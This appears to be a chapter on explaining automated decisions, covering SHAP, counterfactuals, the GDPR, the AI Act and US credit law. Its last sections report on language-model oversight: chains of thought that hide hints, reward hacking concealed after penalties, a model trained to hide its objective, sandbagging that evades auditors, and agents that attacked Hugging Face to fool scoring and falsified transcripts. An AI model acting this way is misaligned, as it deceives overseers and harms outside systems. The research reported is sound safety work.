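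- **The comparison group.** SHAP split the 60 points equally between fever and cough when all combinations of symptoms were equally common. If the comparison group were patients at a clinic who all had a cough, half of them with a fever, the average score would be 40. The fever would then get all of the remaining 40 points and the cough would get none.

Each of these choices is reasonable, so an outsider would find it hard to object to any one of them. Researchers have also shown that a model's owner can manipulate such explanations.

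Bordt and colleagues conclude that a regulator should not rely on the company's explanations. To check whether an explanation matches the model, an examiner has to be able to run test cases through the model and see the results. An examiner who can do that can test directly for discrimination and ignore the explanation. The *Wall Street Journal* had investigated the prices on Staples' website this way. Bordt and colleagues think that, at worst, explanations may persuade people that a decision was objective or justified when it was not.

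They still accept that an explanation can point to some of the factors behind a decision, and that this helps with debugging and science. The results of Adebayo and colleagues suggest that even this claim is slightly too strong.

Their argument about the bank is strong, but it concerns what a bank could do. The experiments show that companies have plenty of room to make a self-serving choice, but do not measure how often they make one. Direct testing also suits the regulator better than the applicant. Even if it showed that the bank treated men and women alike, the applicant would still not know why it had refused her. She would need an explanation of her own case, and her best protection might be a rule that fixes the method in advance, so that the bank cannot choose it after seeing the result. The American commentary partly does this for scorecards, but still lets lenders choose the comparison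 group.

### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that if a decision matters enough to need an explanation, the institution should use a model that people can read. Rudin believes that explaining black boxes instead is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could do catastrophic harm, and gives examples from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision where a readable model might replace a black box.

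The inventors of the explanation tools accept part of this reasoning. Lundberg and Lee write that the best explanation of a simple model is "the model itself". Ribeiro and colleagues admit that an explanation usually cannot be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model. A shorter explanation leaves something out, and the reader cannot tell from the explanation alone whether the omission matters.

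*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) summarizes Rudin's proposed rule that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no readable model is about as accurate. The institution would bear the burden of proof, and the paper predicts that black boxes would rarely, if ever, meet it.

Ribeiro and colleagues had already made the main counterargument in 2016: using readable models means losing some flexibility, accuracy or efficiency. A medical score with five to ten features may work well, but a formula that short cannot classify text. A simple form also doesn't guarantee that people can follow a model. A weighted sum of thousands of features has the same simple form as a credit scorecard, but it has too many terms for anyone to follow.

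Which side is right depends largely on the data. For predicting pneumonia outcomes, a readable model performed nearly as well as the neural network, and for predicting reoffending, a two-factor formula did about as well as COMPAS. Rudin has in mind decisions like these, which are based on a table of facts about a person. The objection is much stronger for images and language, where individual pixels and words mean little.

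Bordt and colleagues were sympathetic to Rudin but cautioned that a legal requirement for readable models might hold back innovation. They also knew of no research on how such models hold up when the parties' interests conflict. They expected readable models to be harder to manipulate, but a bank could still pick, from several equally accurate models, the one whose reasons were easiest to defend. The applicant would at least be arguing about the rule the bank had actually applied.

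*Position* (2026), a paper calling for firmer foundations in explainability research, surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners and found that 18 used readable models, nine of them exclusively. Those nine did not have to check whether their explanations matched the model, because the model itself was the explanation. Only about a fifth of the 43 worked in industry, so the survey is weak evidence of what banks or hospitals use.

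### Knowing the rule is not knowing why it is right

People can understand a model's rules without knowing whether those rules are good. Andrew Selbst, a legal scholar, and Solon Barocas, who studies the ethics of machine learning, made this point in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018). People who ask for an explanation often want to know whether a decision was justified. They learn the rule from a description of the model, then use their intuition to judge whether it makes sense. This works if the rule is that people with large debts are less likely to repay, but it fails if the model has found an unexpected pattern, because the pattern may be a discovery, an accident of the data or a hidden form of discrimination.

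The asthma rule was readable and fitted the data, but nothing in the model showed that following it was dangerous. Similarly, a bank could truthfully tell an applicant that her length of residence had counted against her without either of them knowing whether that was a good reason to refuse a loan.

Selbst and Barocas therefore wanted institutions to explain how a model was developed. Developers would document what they set the model to predict, which data they used, what alternatives they considered and why they made each choice. Davis's TEIRESIAS had prompted experts for a reason whenever they added a rule, and Swartout's XPLAIN had kept a record of its own design. Those records were for users and the programmers who would maintain the system, whereas Selbst and Barocas wanted records that would let people outside the institution judge whether its decisions were justified.

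## The right to an explanation in European and American law, 2016–2026

The EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016, and organisations had to comply with it from May 2018. Like the 1995 directive it replaced, it gives people rights over automated decisions. The leading judgment on those rights, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), reproduces the main provisions:

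- **Articles 13 and 14** require an organisation that uses someone's personal data to tell that person, without waiting for a request, if it makes automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers. It must also give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the likely consequences.
- **Article 15** entitles the person to ask for the same information.
- **Article 22** gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such decisions if it needs them for a contract, if the law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.
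- **Recital 71**, a paragraph of the preamble, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. It lists the same three safeguards as Article 22 and adds the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached".

The word "explanation" does not appear in any of these articles. Recitals help courts interpret EU law but do not impose duties on their own, so it was unclear whether a rejected applicant could demand the reasons for her rejection.

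### Does the right exist?

Oxford researchers Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in 2016 that the GDPR would in effect create a "right to explanation". They thought an adequate explanation would at least describe how a model's inputs relate to its predictions, so that a person could find out, for example, which facts mattered most. They were writing for machine-learning researchers and saw the new law as a reason to build models that people could understand. Their phrase spread quickly, often with the claim that the regulation would require explanations of all decisions made by algorithms.

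Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, also at Oxford, replied that no such right existed. Their best evidence was that an earlier draft had included a right to an explanation in the binding text, and legislators had moved it to the preamble. This suggests they left it out of Article 22 deliberately.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi also relied on timing. An organisation has to provide the information in Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR when it collects the data, before it has decided anything, so it can only describe how its system works in general. Article 15 uses the same words and refers to "envisaged" consequences, so they read it as requiring only the same general description. On this reading, a bank would have to tell applicants that it scores them on income and debts, but not why it refused one of them. They regretted this result and proposed changes to the law.

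Selbst and the legal scholar Julia Powles thought the plain text did support a right to explanation. They argued that information is "meaningful" only if the person who receives it, who probably has no technical training, can understand it and use it to exercise her other rights. They also doubted that anyone could fully describe a system without explaining its individual decisions, since a person who knows exactly how a model works and what data went into it can work out the result.

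Wachter and colleagues described more accurately what the legislators did. But Selbst and Powles better explained what Article 22 needs in order to work, because an applicant who is entitled to contest a refusal has little basis for doing so without knowing the reason for it.

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, who study technology law, warned that the right to an explanation might disappoint people even if it existed. People with a complaint about their data usually want action, and an explanation does not change the decision. Edwards and Veale thought outside audits of a system could do more good.

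### The smallest change that would have mattered

In 2017 Wachter and Mittelstadt, with the computer scientist Chris Russell, proposed that organisations give people counterfactual explanations, whether or not the law required it, and set out a way to calculate them. They wanted the explanations to help the affected person understand the decision, contest it, or get a better result next time.

To find a counterfactual, a program searches for an altered application *x′* that solves

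$$\underset{x'}{\operatorname{argmin}}\;\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

Here *x* is the real application, *f* is the model and *y′* is the score the applicant needed. The squared term measures how far the altered application's score is from *y′*, and *d* measures how far the altered application is from the real one. The number λ sets how much reaching the needed score matters. The program raises λ until the altered application's score is close enough to *y′*.

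The distance *d* has to combine euros with years. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommended dividing each change by the typical spread of that fact among applicants:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the middle value of all applicants' distances from the median. If the MAD for income is €10,000, a €10,000 change in income counts as 1.

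Suppose a bank gives applicants 2 points for every €1,000 of yearly income and 6 for every year in their current job, and subtracts 3 for every €1,000 of debt. The pass mark is 60. A woman with an income of €30,000, debts of €8,000 and one year in her job scores 60 − 24 + 6 = 42, so she needs another 18 points.

| Fact | Her figure | MAD | Change that would add 18 points | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
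| Yearly income | €30,000 | €10,000 | €9,000 more | 0.90 |
| Debts | €8,000 | €3,000 | €6,000 less | 2.00 |
| Time in present job | 1 year | 4 years | 3 years more | 0.75 |

The shortest distance is 0.75, so the bank would tell her that it would have approved the loan if she had been in her job for four years. Combining changes would not shorten the distance, because each unit of distance adds 24 points for time in the job, 20 for income and 9 for debts.

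The example also shows why λ has to be large. If λ is 1, the penalty is 18² = 324 for leaving the application unchanged and only 0.75 for changing the time in the job. If λ is 0.001, the penalty for leaving the application unchanged is 0.324, so the program would return the application that had just failed.

This explanation leaves out much of the decision. The applicant doesn't learn that a higher income would also have worked, an option that may be more useful to her than waiting three years. Wachter and colleagues suggested giving people several counterfactuals for this reason. But the formula treats the facts as independent. If she earned the extra €9,000 by moving to a new job, her time in the job would fall to zero and she would score 54, still not enough.

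The answer also depends on how distance is measured. If the MAD for time in a job were two years, the distance for the change in job tenure would double to 1.5, and the bank would tell her about her income instead. Bordt and colleagues worried about this kind of choice.

Counterfactuals can reveal discrimination but cannot rule it out. Wachter and colleagues tested their method on a model that predicted the grades of American law students. Some counterfactuals for black students changed the student's race as well as the test score, which showed that the model was using race. But a model may use race even when a counterfactual leaves it unchanged, because a smaller change to something else may have been enough to produce the same result.

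Wachter and colleagues counted it as an advantage that a company could give counterfactuals without disclosing its model. This makes counterfactuals easier for companies to accept, but it also means an applicant has to take the company's word for them.

### When a score is a decision

Article 22 covers only decisions based *solely* on automated processing. In the refused-loan example, a loan officer turned the woman down after seeing her score. The bank could therefore argue that a person had made the decision and that it did not have to explain the logic to her.

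The credit agency SCHUFA made a similar argument about a German loan applicant, whom the court calls OQ. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When OQ asked about the score, SCHUFA disclosed it and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It argued that it had only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision.

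The Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023. According to the law firm Arthur Cox in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract with someone. The judges were concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the borrower would have to ask the lender to explain the score, and the lender generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates it.

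The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. But "draws strongly" is a loose test, and an applicant has few ways of knowing how much weight an officer gave to her score. The case concerned a score from an outside agency, so the court did not have to decide whether the ruling covers a bank that calculates its own scores, though the same reasoning would seem to apply.

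### A phone contract for €10 a month

The Court of Justice first ruled on what people must be told about the logic of a decision in February 2025. The case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells credit assessments, had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to disclose meaningful information about the logic. The company went to court, claiming that because of a trade secret it did not have to tell her any more. By then it had told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting".

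In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court decided that this was not enough for CK to understand her score. The decision became final, but Dun & Bradstreet gave her no further information. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, refused because it thought the company had already complied. CK then took the city to court.

The Viennese court appointed an expert to work out what Dun & Bradstreet should disclose. His or her list had four items:

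- the personal data that went into each factor, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted CK to receive a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the explanation was true. She had good reason to check, because the information Dun & Bradstreet had given her described her credit as very good, although the phone company had turned her down for poor credit.

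### What the company must explain

The Viennese court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The explanation must cover how the automated system works and the result it reached about the person. It is mainly meant to let people use their Article 22 rights to express a view and contest a decision, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for the decision.

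The judgment is close to the argument Selbst and Powles made in 2017. The judges used Recital 71, which they did not treat as binding by itself, to interpret an article that is binding. Wachter and colleagues had read the same article as requiring only a general description, which is incompatible with the judgment.

The judges then ruled that the company has to describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used. The description has to be concise and easy to understand. A complicated formula or a detailed list of every step is not enough by itself, and a company can't withhold an explanation because its system is complicated.

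The Court of Justice suggested that, for credit profiling, the Viennese court could accept an explanation of how far a change in the person's data would have led to a different result. Wachter and Mittelstadt, who had argued that the right to an explanation did not exist, had proposed this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual.

The judges accepted that CK was entitled to an explanation of the mismatch between the information she had received and the assessment that led to her refusal. They added that she could also use her ordinary right of access to obtain the profile and check her personal data. But they did not adopt the expert's whole list as a minimum or require companies to give people everything needed to recalculate a score.

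CK could not tell whether Dun & Bradstreet's explanation was true. A counterfactual from the same company would not solve this problem, because she could not test a claim that, for example, an older applicant would have passed. The words "actually applied" make a false explanation unlawful, as do the American rules on credit scoring, but someone with access to the model has to discover that the explanation is false.

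### Who decides what is secret

The judges ruled that if a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

Austrian law had generally denied people access to information if disclosure would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exception because the interests must be weighed in each case. In the German case of 2014, SCHUFA was able to keep its weights secret. A credit agency may still be able to do so, but it no longer makes the final decision on whether its secret outweighs the borrower's right.

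This suits the conflict of interest that Bordt and colleagues described, since an official can inspect the real calculation without publishing it, but it is slow. CK won her first court case in October 2019, and more than five years later she had a ruling on what the law means but no explanation of her score. The Court of Justice of the European Union does not settle the dispute itself, according to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), so the judges in Vienna again had to decide what Dun & Bradstreet owed her.

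In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR to state when organisations may make fully automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. Under the proposal, a bank could rely on the exception for contracts even if an employee could have made the same decision. The Commission also proposed letting organisations refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. This could affect applicants who want an explanation in order to sue, depending on how courts interpret it.

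The AI legislation that the EU adopted in July 2026 did not include these changes. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* lists the original Article 22 as still in force in the EU. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22 with four new articles.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU added a second right to an explanation in its AI Act of 2024. *Article 86*, whose current wording is on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system and that affect someone legally or in a similarly significant way. If the affected person considers that the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

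The high-risk systems are those listed in Annex III, including systems for judging creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and assessing students. Annex III also lists systems that help run critical infrastructure, but Article 86 does not apply to them.

Unlike the GDPR, the new right doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it can cover a decision by a loan officer who considers a score alongside other evidence. It also entitles the applicant to an account of the whole decision, including how the officer used the score, whereas the GDPR focuses on the logic of the automated part.

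Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, therefore expects it to have limited practical effect, saying it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR. The SCHUFA ruling leaves Article 86 with less to cover, because more decisions now count as automated under the GDPR.

BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European federation of consumer organisations, argues that the court's reasoning about Dun & Bradstreet should also guide how Article 86 is interpreted. BEUC argues that an explanation must help people recognise a possible breach of the AI Act, such as a lack of human oversight, so that they can complain to the authority that enforces it. It wants official guidelines to encourage organisations to explain decisions without waiting for a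 request, and to require them to give reasons when they refuse to explain one. It fears that the right will become a formality without guidance.

BEUC's reading would make Article 86 much more useful, but it goes beyond the text. Someone could receive a clear account of the main elements of a decision without learning whether the developer had tested the system properly.

### When Article 86 applies

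The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. For systems in Annex III, the first three sections of Chapter III now apply from 2 December 2027. These sections define high-risk systems and set out the duties of the companies that develop and use them.

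The Omnibus did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86. The law firm Steptoe confirms in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that duties the amendments do not specifically address keep their original dates. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu also gives 2 August 2026 as the date for the right to an explanation, so the right is formally already in force.

It is doubtful whether anyone can use the right in Article 86 yet, because the rule that classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk has been postponed until December 2027. A bank could argue that its credit model is not legally a high-risk system until then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

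The amended Article 111 also favours the bank. If a high-risk system was in use before the postponed rules take effect, the act applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this exempts every credit model now in use from Article 86 until at least December 2027. A private bank could remain exempt after that if it never significantly changes its model, although public authorities have to comply by August 2030.

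People may also not know that they have anything to ask about. Article 26, one of the postponed rules, requires organisations to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* lists this notice as one of the rights affected by the July 2026 changes. For now, Europeans who want an explanation of a credit score have to rely mainly on the GDPR.

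### American lenders and complex models

American lenders already had to give specific reasons for refusing credit. The question was whether a lender could use a model so complicated that the lender itself did not know the reasons.

In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a circular, a document that explains how it interprets the law, saying that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons for denying credit. The complexity of the technology is no defence. The bureau added that a lender using post hoc explanation methods, such as LIME and SHAP, must be able to check that their approximations are accurate, which may not be possible for models that are hard to interpret.

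A second circular, in September 2023, dealt with the sample form that lenders often use for refusal letters. Lenders may not tick the nearest reason on the form if it does not reflect the real one. If a lender reduces a customer's credit limit because of where she shops and what she buys, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason, and the lender would have to give more detail about the purchases that counted against her. Terry Fischl had won his appeal against GMAC on much the same point forty years earlier.

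These duties come from the 1976 law and Regulation B, so withdrawing the circulars would not remove them. Under Regulation B, a lender must do more than tell an applicant that she failed to meet its internal standards or did not reach the qualifying score. Without the circulars, a lender could still argue in court about how much detail the law requires, but it would struggle to argue that "the model scored you too low" is a specific reason.

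The American and European rules would treat the woman in the refused-loan example differently, depending on how the bank reached its decision. The table assumes that the bank approved or refused loans under a contract exception, and that Article 86 has taken full effect:

| How the bank decided | GDPR explanation | Article 86 explanation | American statement of reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software refused her automatically | Yes | Not needed, since the GDPR applies | Yes |
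| The officer relied heavily on the score | Probably, after the SCHUFA ruling | Only if the GDPR does not apply | Yes |
| The officer weighed the score against other evidence | Probably not | Yes, if she considers that the refusal harmed her rights | Yes |
| The officer used no AI | No | No | Yes |

The American right is the easiest to use because it applies no matter how much the loan officer relied on the software, but it covers only credit. The European rights also cover jobs, education and public services. A European explanation has to help the applicant contest the decision, whereas an American lender can list its main reasons without explaining how they affected the score.

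### State laws beyond credit

Some American states have extended the right to an explanation to other kinds of decisions. Minnesota's consumer privacy law, which took effect in July 2025, applies to profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate people. If a company uses profiling to make an important decision about someone, such as whether to offer them housing, that person can question the result and learn the reason for it. If feasible, the company must also tell them what they could have done, and could do in future, to get a different decision.

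This comes close to writing counterfactual explanations into law. Such explanations can cite things a person can't change, such as her age, but here the company has to describe actions she could take. People can also review the data behind the decision and, if the data was wrong, have the company correct it and reconsider the decision. The teachers in Houston had no such right when the school district refused to recalculate individual scores.

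Connecticut passed a law in 2025 that gives people a similar right to question profiling from July 2026. California's privacy regulator has adopted rules that will let people ask how an automated system reached an important decision about them, but companies already using such systems have until January 2027 to comply.

Minnesota's law exempts banks and credit unions, so the woman who was refused a loan could not use it to find out what she should have done differently. She would still have to work that out from the reasons in her refusal letter.

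## Language models: explanations as evidence for developers, auditors and the public, 2022–2026

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers train one general model and then have to find out what it can do, and they may discover an ability or a fault only after people have started using it. By 2026 they were also running models as agents, which use software tools and can work for hours or days without supervision. When an agent misbehaves, its developer needs to see what the program was doing when it went wrong, much as Shortliffe did with MYCIN. But an agent can also damage other people's systems, so auditors, governments and the public want to see what it was doing too.

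Researchers get evidence about how a language model reaches an answer mainly by examining the calculations inside it or by reading its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before it answers. Wei and colleagues at Google made chain of thought widely known in January 2022. When they gave a model a few examples with the reasoning written out, the share of school maths problems it solved rose from about 18 to 57 per cent. They mainly wanted better answers, but they also pointed out that a developer could use the text to find where the reasoning had failed, as experts were meant to do with TEIRESIAS. They left open whether the text described what the model had actually computed.

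A language model's explanation of how it reached an answer sometimes does not match the computation that produced it. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, traced how one of them added 36 and 59. Some internal pathways estimated the size of the sum while others computed its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the one. It had presumably learned this from texts in which people explain how they add.

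### Reading words that a model does not write

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a way to read part of a model's internal state as words. For each token, a model holds a long list of numbers called a vector. A series of layers adds information to the vector, and the model uses the final version to choose the next token. An older tool, the logit lens, reads a vector from the middle of the model as if it were a final one. This produces gibberish in earlier layers because the layers do not all store information in the same way.

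Gurnee and colleagues corrected for this by measuring how a small change to a middle vector affects the final vectors, for the current token and for later ones. They averaged the effect over a thousand texts, to separate a general readiness to produce a word from the use of that word in one context. The result for each layer is a table of numbers, *J*, which converts a middle vector into an approximate final one:

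$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right] \qquad\qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\bigr)$$

Here *h* is a vector, ℓ is the layer, *t* is the current token, *t′* is that token or a later one, and 𝔼 is the average. *W* is the model's table for turning a final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, "norm" rescales the vector, and "softmax" turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1. Mathematicians call a table of such effects a Jacobian, so the tool is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

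Suppose vectors have only two numbers, and in a final vector the first is the score for "cat" and the second is the score for "halfway". The logit lens decodes a vector of (3, 1) from a middle layer as "cat". But if the later layers usually double the first number and then swap the two, *J* turns (3, 1) into (1, 6), and the J-lens decodes it as "halfway".

In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model wrote only the count. In its internal state, the J-lens found "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the instruction nor the output, along with words about introspection such as "thoughts". In other tests, it showed that a model had detected a bug in some code or a hidden attack in search results. When the researchers suppressed the part of the internal state that the J-lens reads, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with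 complex reasoning, which indicates that the model uses this part to reason.

The most useful results for a developer concern safety tests. Words such as "leverage" and "panic" sometimes appeared in the J-lens when nothing similar appeared in the output. "Fake" and "fictional" did too, which suggested that the model had recognised the situation as a test. When the researchers removed these signs of recognition, the model could show malicious behaviour that the test had not revealed. A model may therefore pass a safety test partly because it recognised the test.

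The researchers also used the J-lens on two models trained to misbehave. The J-lens showed "secretly" and "trick" in a model disposed to write malicious code, and "reward" and "bias" in one that exploited flaws in the software used to score models during training. The researchers already knew what was wrong with both models. The J-lens has yet to pass the harder test of detecting a problem when nobody knows what to look for, which heat maps failed in experiments by Adebayo and colleagues.

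Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The J-lens is an approximation, it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in about the first third of a model's layers. Someone also has to decide what a word like "trick" means in a particular case.

Outsiders can partly check the method. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on a model whose parameters are public. Anthropic published a summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026). It also invited comments from experts, including two neuroscientists whose theory of consciousness had inspired the work (*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace*). But Anthropic does not release Claude's parameters, so readers have to rely on its account of what the J-lens found in the model.

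### Did the chain of thought mention the hint?

Reading a chain of thought takes no special tools, but the reader needs to know how much it leaves out. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in 2025 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, two models trained to write long chains of thought. They asked each model every multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with one. The hint might be a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A, or an answer hidden in the question's data. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought would mention the hint. The researchers corrected their figures for changes that happened by chance.

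Claude's chain of thought mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek's 39 per cent. One hint stated that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, which a developer would want to know about. Claude's chain of thought mentioned this hint in 41 per cent of cases and DeepSeek's in 19 per cent. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that included it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

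In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model by rewarding it for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The model learned to choose them more than 99 per cent of the time. In five of the six versions, its chain of thought mentioned the hint in fewer than 2 per cent of cases. A developer who relied on the chain of thought to detect this cheating would have missed nearly all of it in those versions.

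These numbers would also matter to the woman who was refused a loan. If a bank assessed her application with a language model, it could easily send her an edited version of the model's chain of thought as its reasons. The letter might be clear and specific, but American law requires the reasons to describe the factors the lender actually considered. A chain of thought that usually omits a decisive hint is poor evidence of what those factors were.

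Tests with multiple-choice questions probably understate how much chains of thought reveal on harder tasks. A model can follow a hint without writing it down, but it may be unable to complete a long programming task without writing out its plan. In another 2025 study, OpenAI used a second model to look for cheating by a programming agent. The second model caught 95 per cent of the cheating when it could read the agent's chain of thought, and 60 per cent when it could see only the agent's actions. When OpenAI then penalised the agent for revealing an intention to cheat in its chain of thought, the agent kept cheating but no longer revealed the intention there.

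Developers therefore want to know whether a model could hide its reasoning if it had a motive to. In a study described in The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, researchers from OpenAI and three universities gave at least 13 models instructions about their chains of thought, such as to answer a genetics question without writing the word "chromosome". Most of the models complied less than 10 per cent of the time, although they followed similar instructions about their final answers 38 to 69 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 broke a ban on the word "XOR", noted its mistake, then used the word four more times. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised compliance by at most four percentage points.

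This is reassuring about deliberate concealment, but a chain of thought can be incomplete even if the model has almost no ability to control it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied most often, at 36 per cent, and DeepSeek R1 least often, at 0.1 per cent, yet both usually failed to mention the hint.

OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. It reported that the chain of thought had become less monitorable in GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026.

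### Four teams and a hidden objective

In an experiment published in March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find out what a model had learned to aim for. They trained a model with a hidden objective and let four teams investigate it for three days. The teams did not know the objective or how the researchers had produced it.

The objective concerned reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 flaws that reward models might have, such as scoring recipes higher if they contained chocolate, and trained the language model on documents that described them. They then trained it to exploit most of these flaws. The language model also exploited the rest, so it had learned a more general objective, which was to write whatever the documents described reward models as scoring highly. The researchers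 also trained it not to reveal this objective when asked.

Three teams had the model's parameters and its training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, trying prompts that might provoke unusual behaviour, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal vectors into parts that people can more easily interpret. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its answers, and it did not find the objective.

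Many outside auditors work under conditions like the fourth team's. The experiment suggests that they could question a model for days, notice that its recipes contain too much chocolate, and still not discover why. But the experiment had only four teams, whose members differed in skill as well as access. The three successful teams had both the parameters and the data, so their success does not show which an auditor needs more. Searching the training data explains how a model came to behave as it does. That kind of explanation is closer to the development records that Selbst and Barocas wanted than to research on internal computations.

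Access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee that auditors will detect hidden abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a contest in which one team trained some models to hide their abilities, and a second team with access to the models' internals could not reliably identify them. The most effective method was to train a model briefly on a correct example, which brought out hidden abilities but also improved some models that had not been trained to hide anything.

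### Why agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later let three outside researchers investigate at its offices for six days. Two worked for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), uses the agents' chains of thought to explain the incident to the public.

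The investigators had two main sets of records. The first contained more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had sent to one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. The second contained about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its unedited chain of thought. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long.

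According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI first said that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test, but METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. Because of an unintended fault in the test, many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way. They soon found another way to produce the right answers, but they wrongly believed that the scoring software would read their transcripts and reject answers they had obtained improperly.

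The agents' actions could not have shown whether they were looking for solutions or for information about the scoring, because they would have searched many of the same places either way. The difference matters to a developer because it affects the remedy. If the agents wanted solutions, the obvious remedy is to protect the solutions better. METR's explanation suggests that OpenAI should also remove the impossible tasks.

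METR based its account of the motive partly on 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It used AI software to label the reasons in each agent's chain of thought, allowing more than one per agent. The software labeled 97 agents as interested in the scoring, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. When limited to one main reason per agent, it labeled about 60 with the scoring and about 30 with solutions or records. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully, and it thought the two most common motives were often hard to tell apart.

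It was more confident that the agents had recognized in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their task. One agent noted this in its chain of thought, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The report gives several reasons for caution. The investigators could not read so much text, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5 per cent of the attacking agents. The model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. They found no case of it lying, but were not confident that they would have caught one.

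METR's transcripts were also incomplete, covering by its estimate a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on their main message board. At least 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently as small tests. The agents showed no similar interest in altering their chains of thought. METR isn't sure why, but suggests it may be because OpenAI tries not to train models on that text.

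The other 95 per cent or so of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model. OpenAI had shut it down and would not let the investigators use it, so they could not repeat the situation with one thing changed, for example by giving the agents only tasks they could complete. In the hint experiments, researchers could tell that the chain of thought had left something out only because they had made this kind of comparison.

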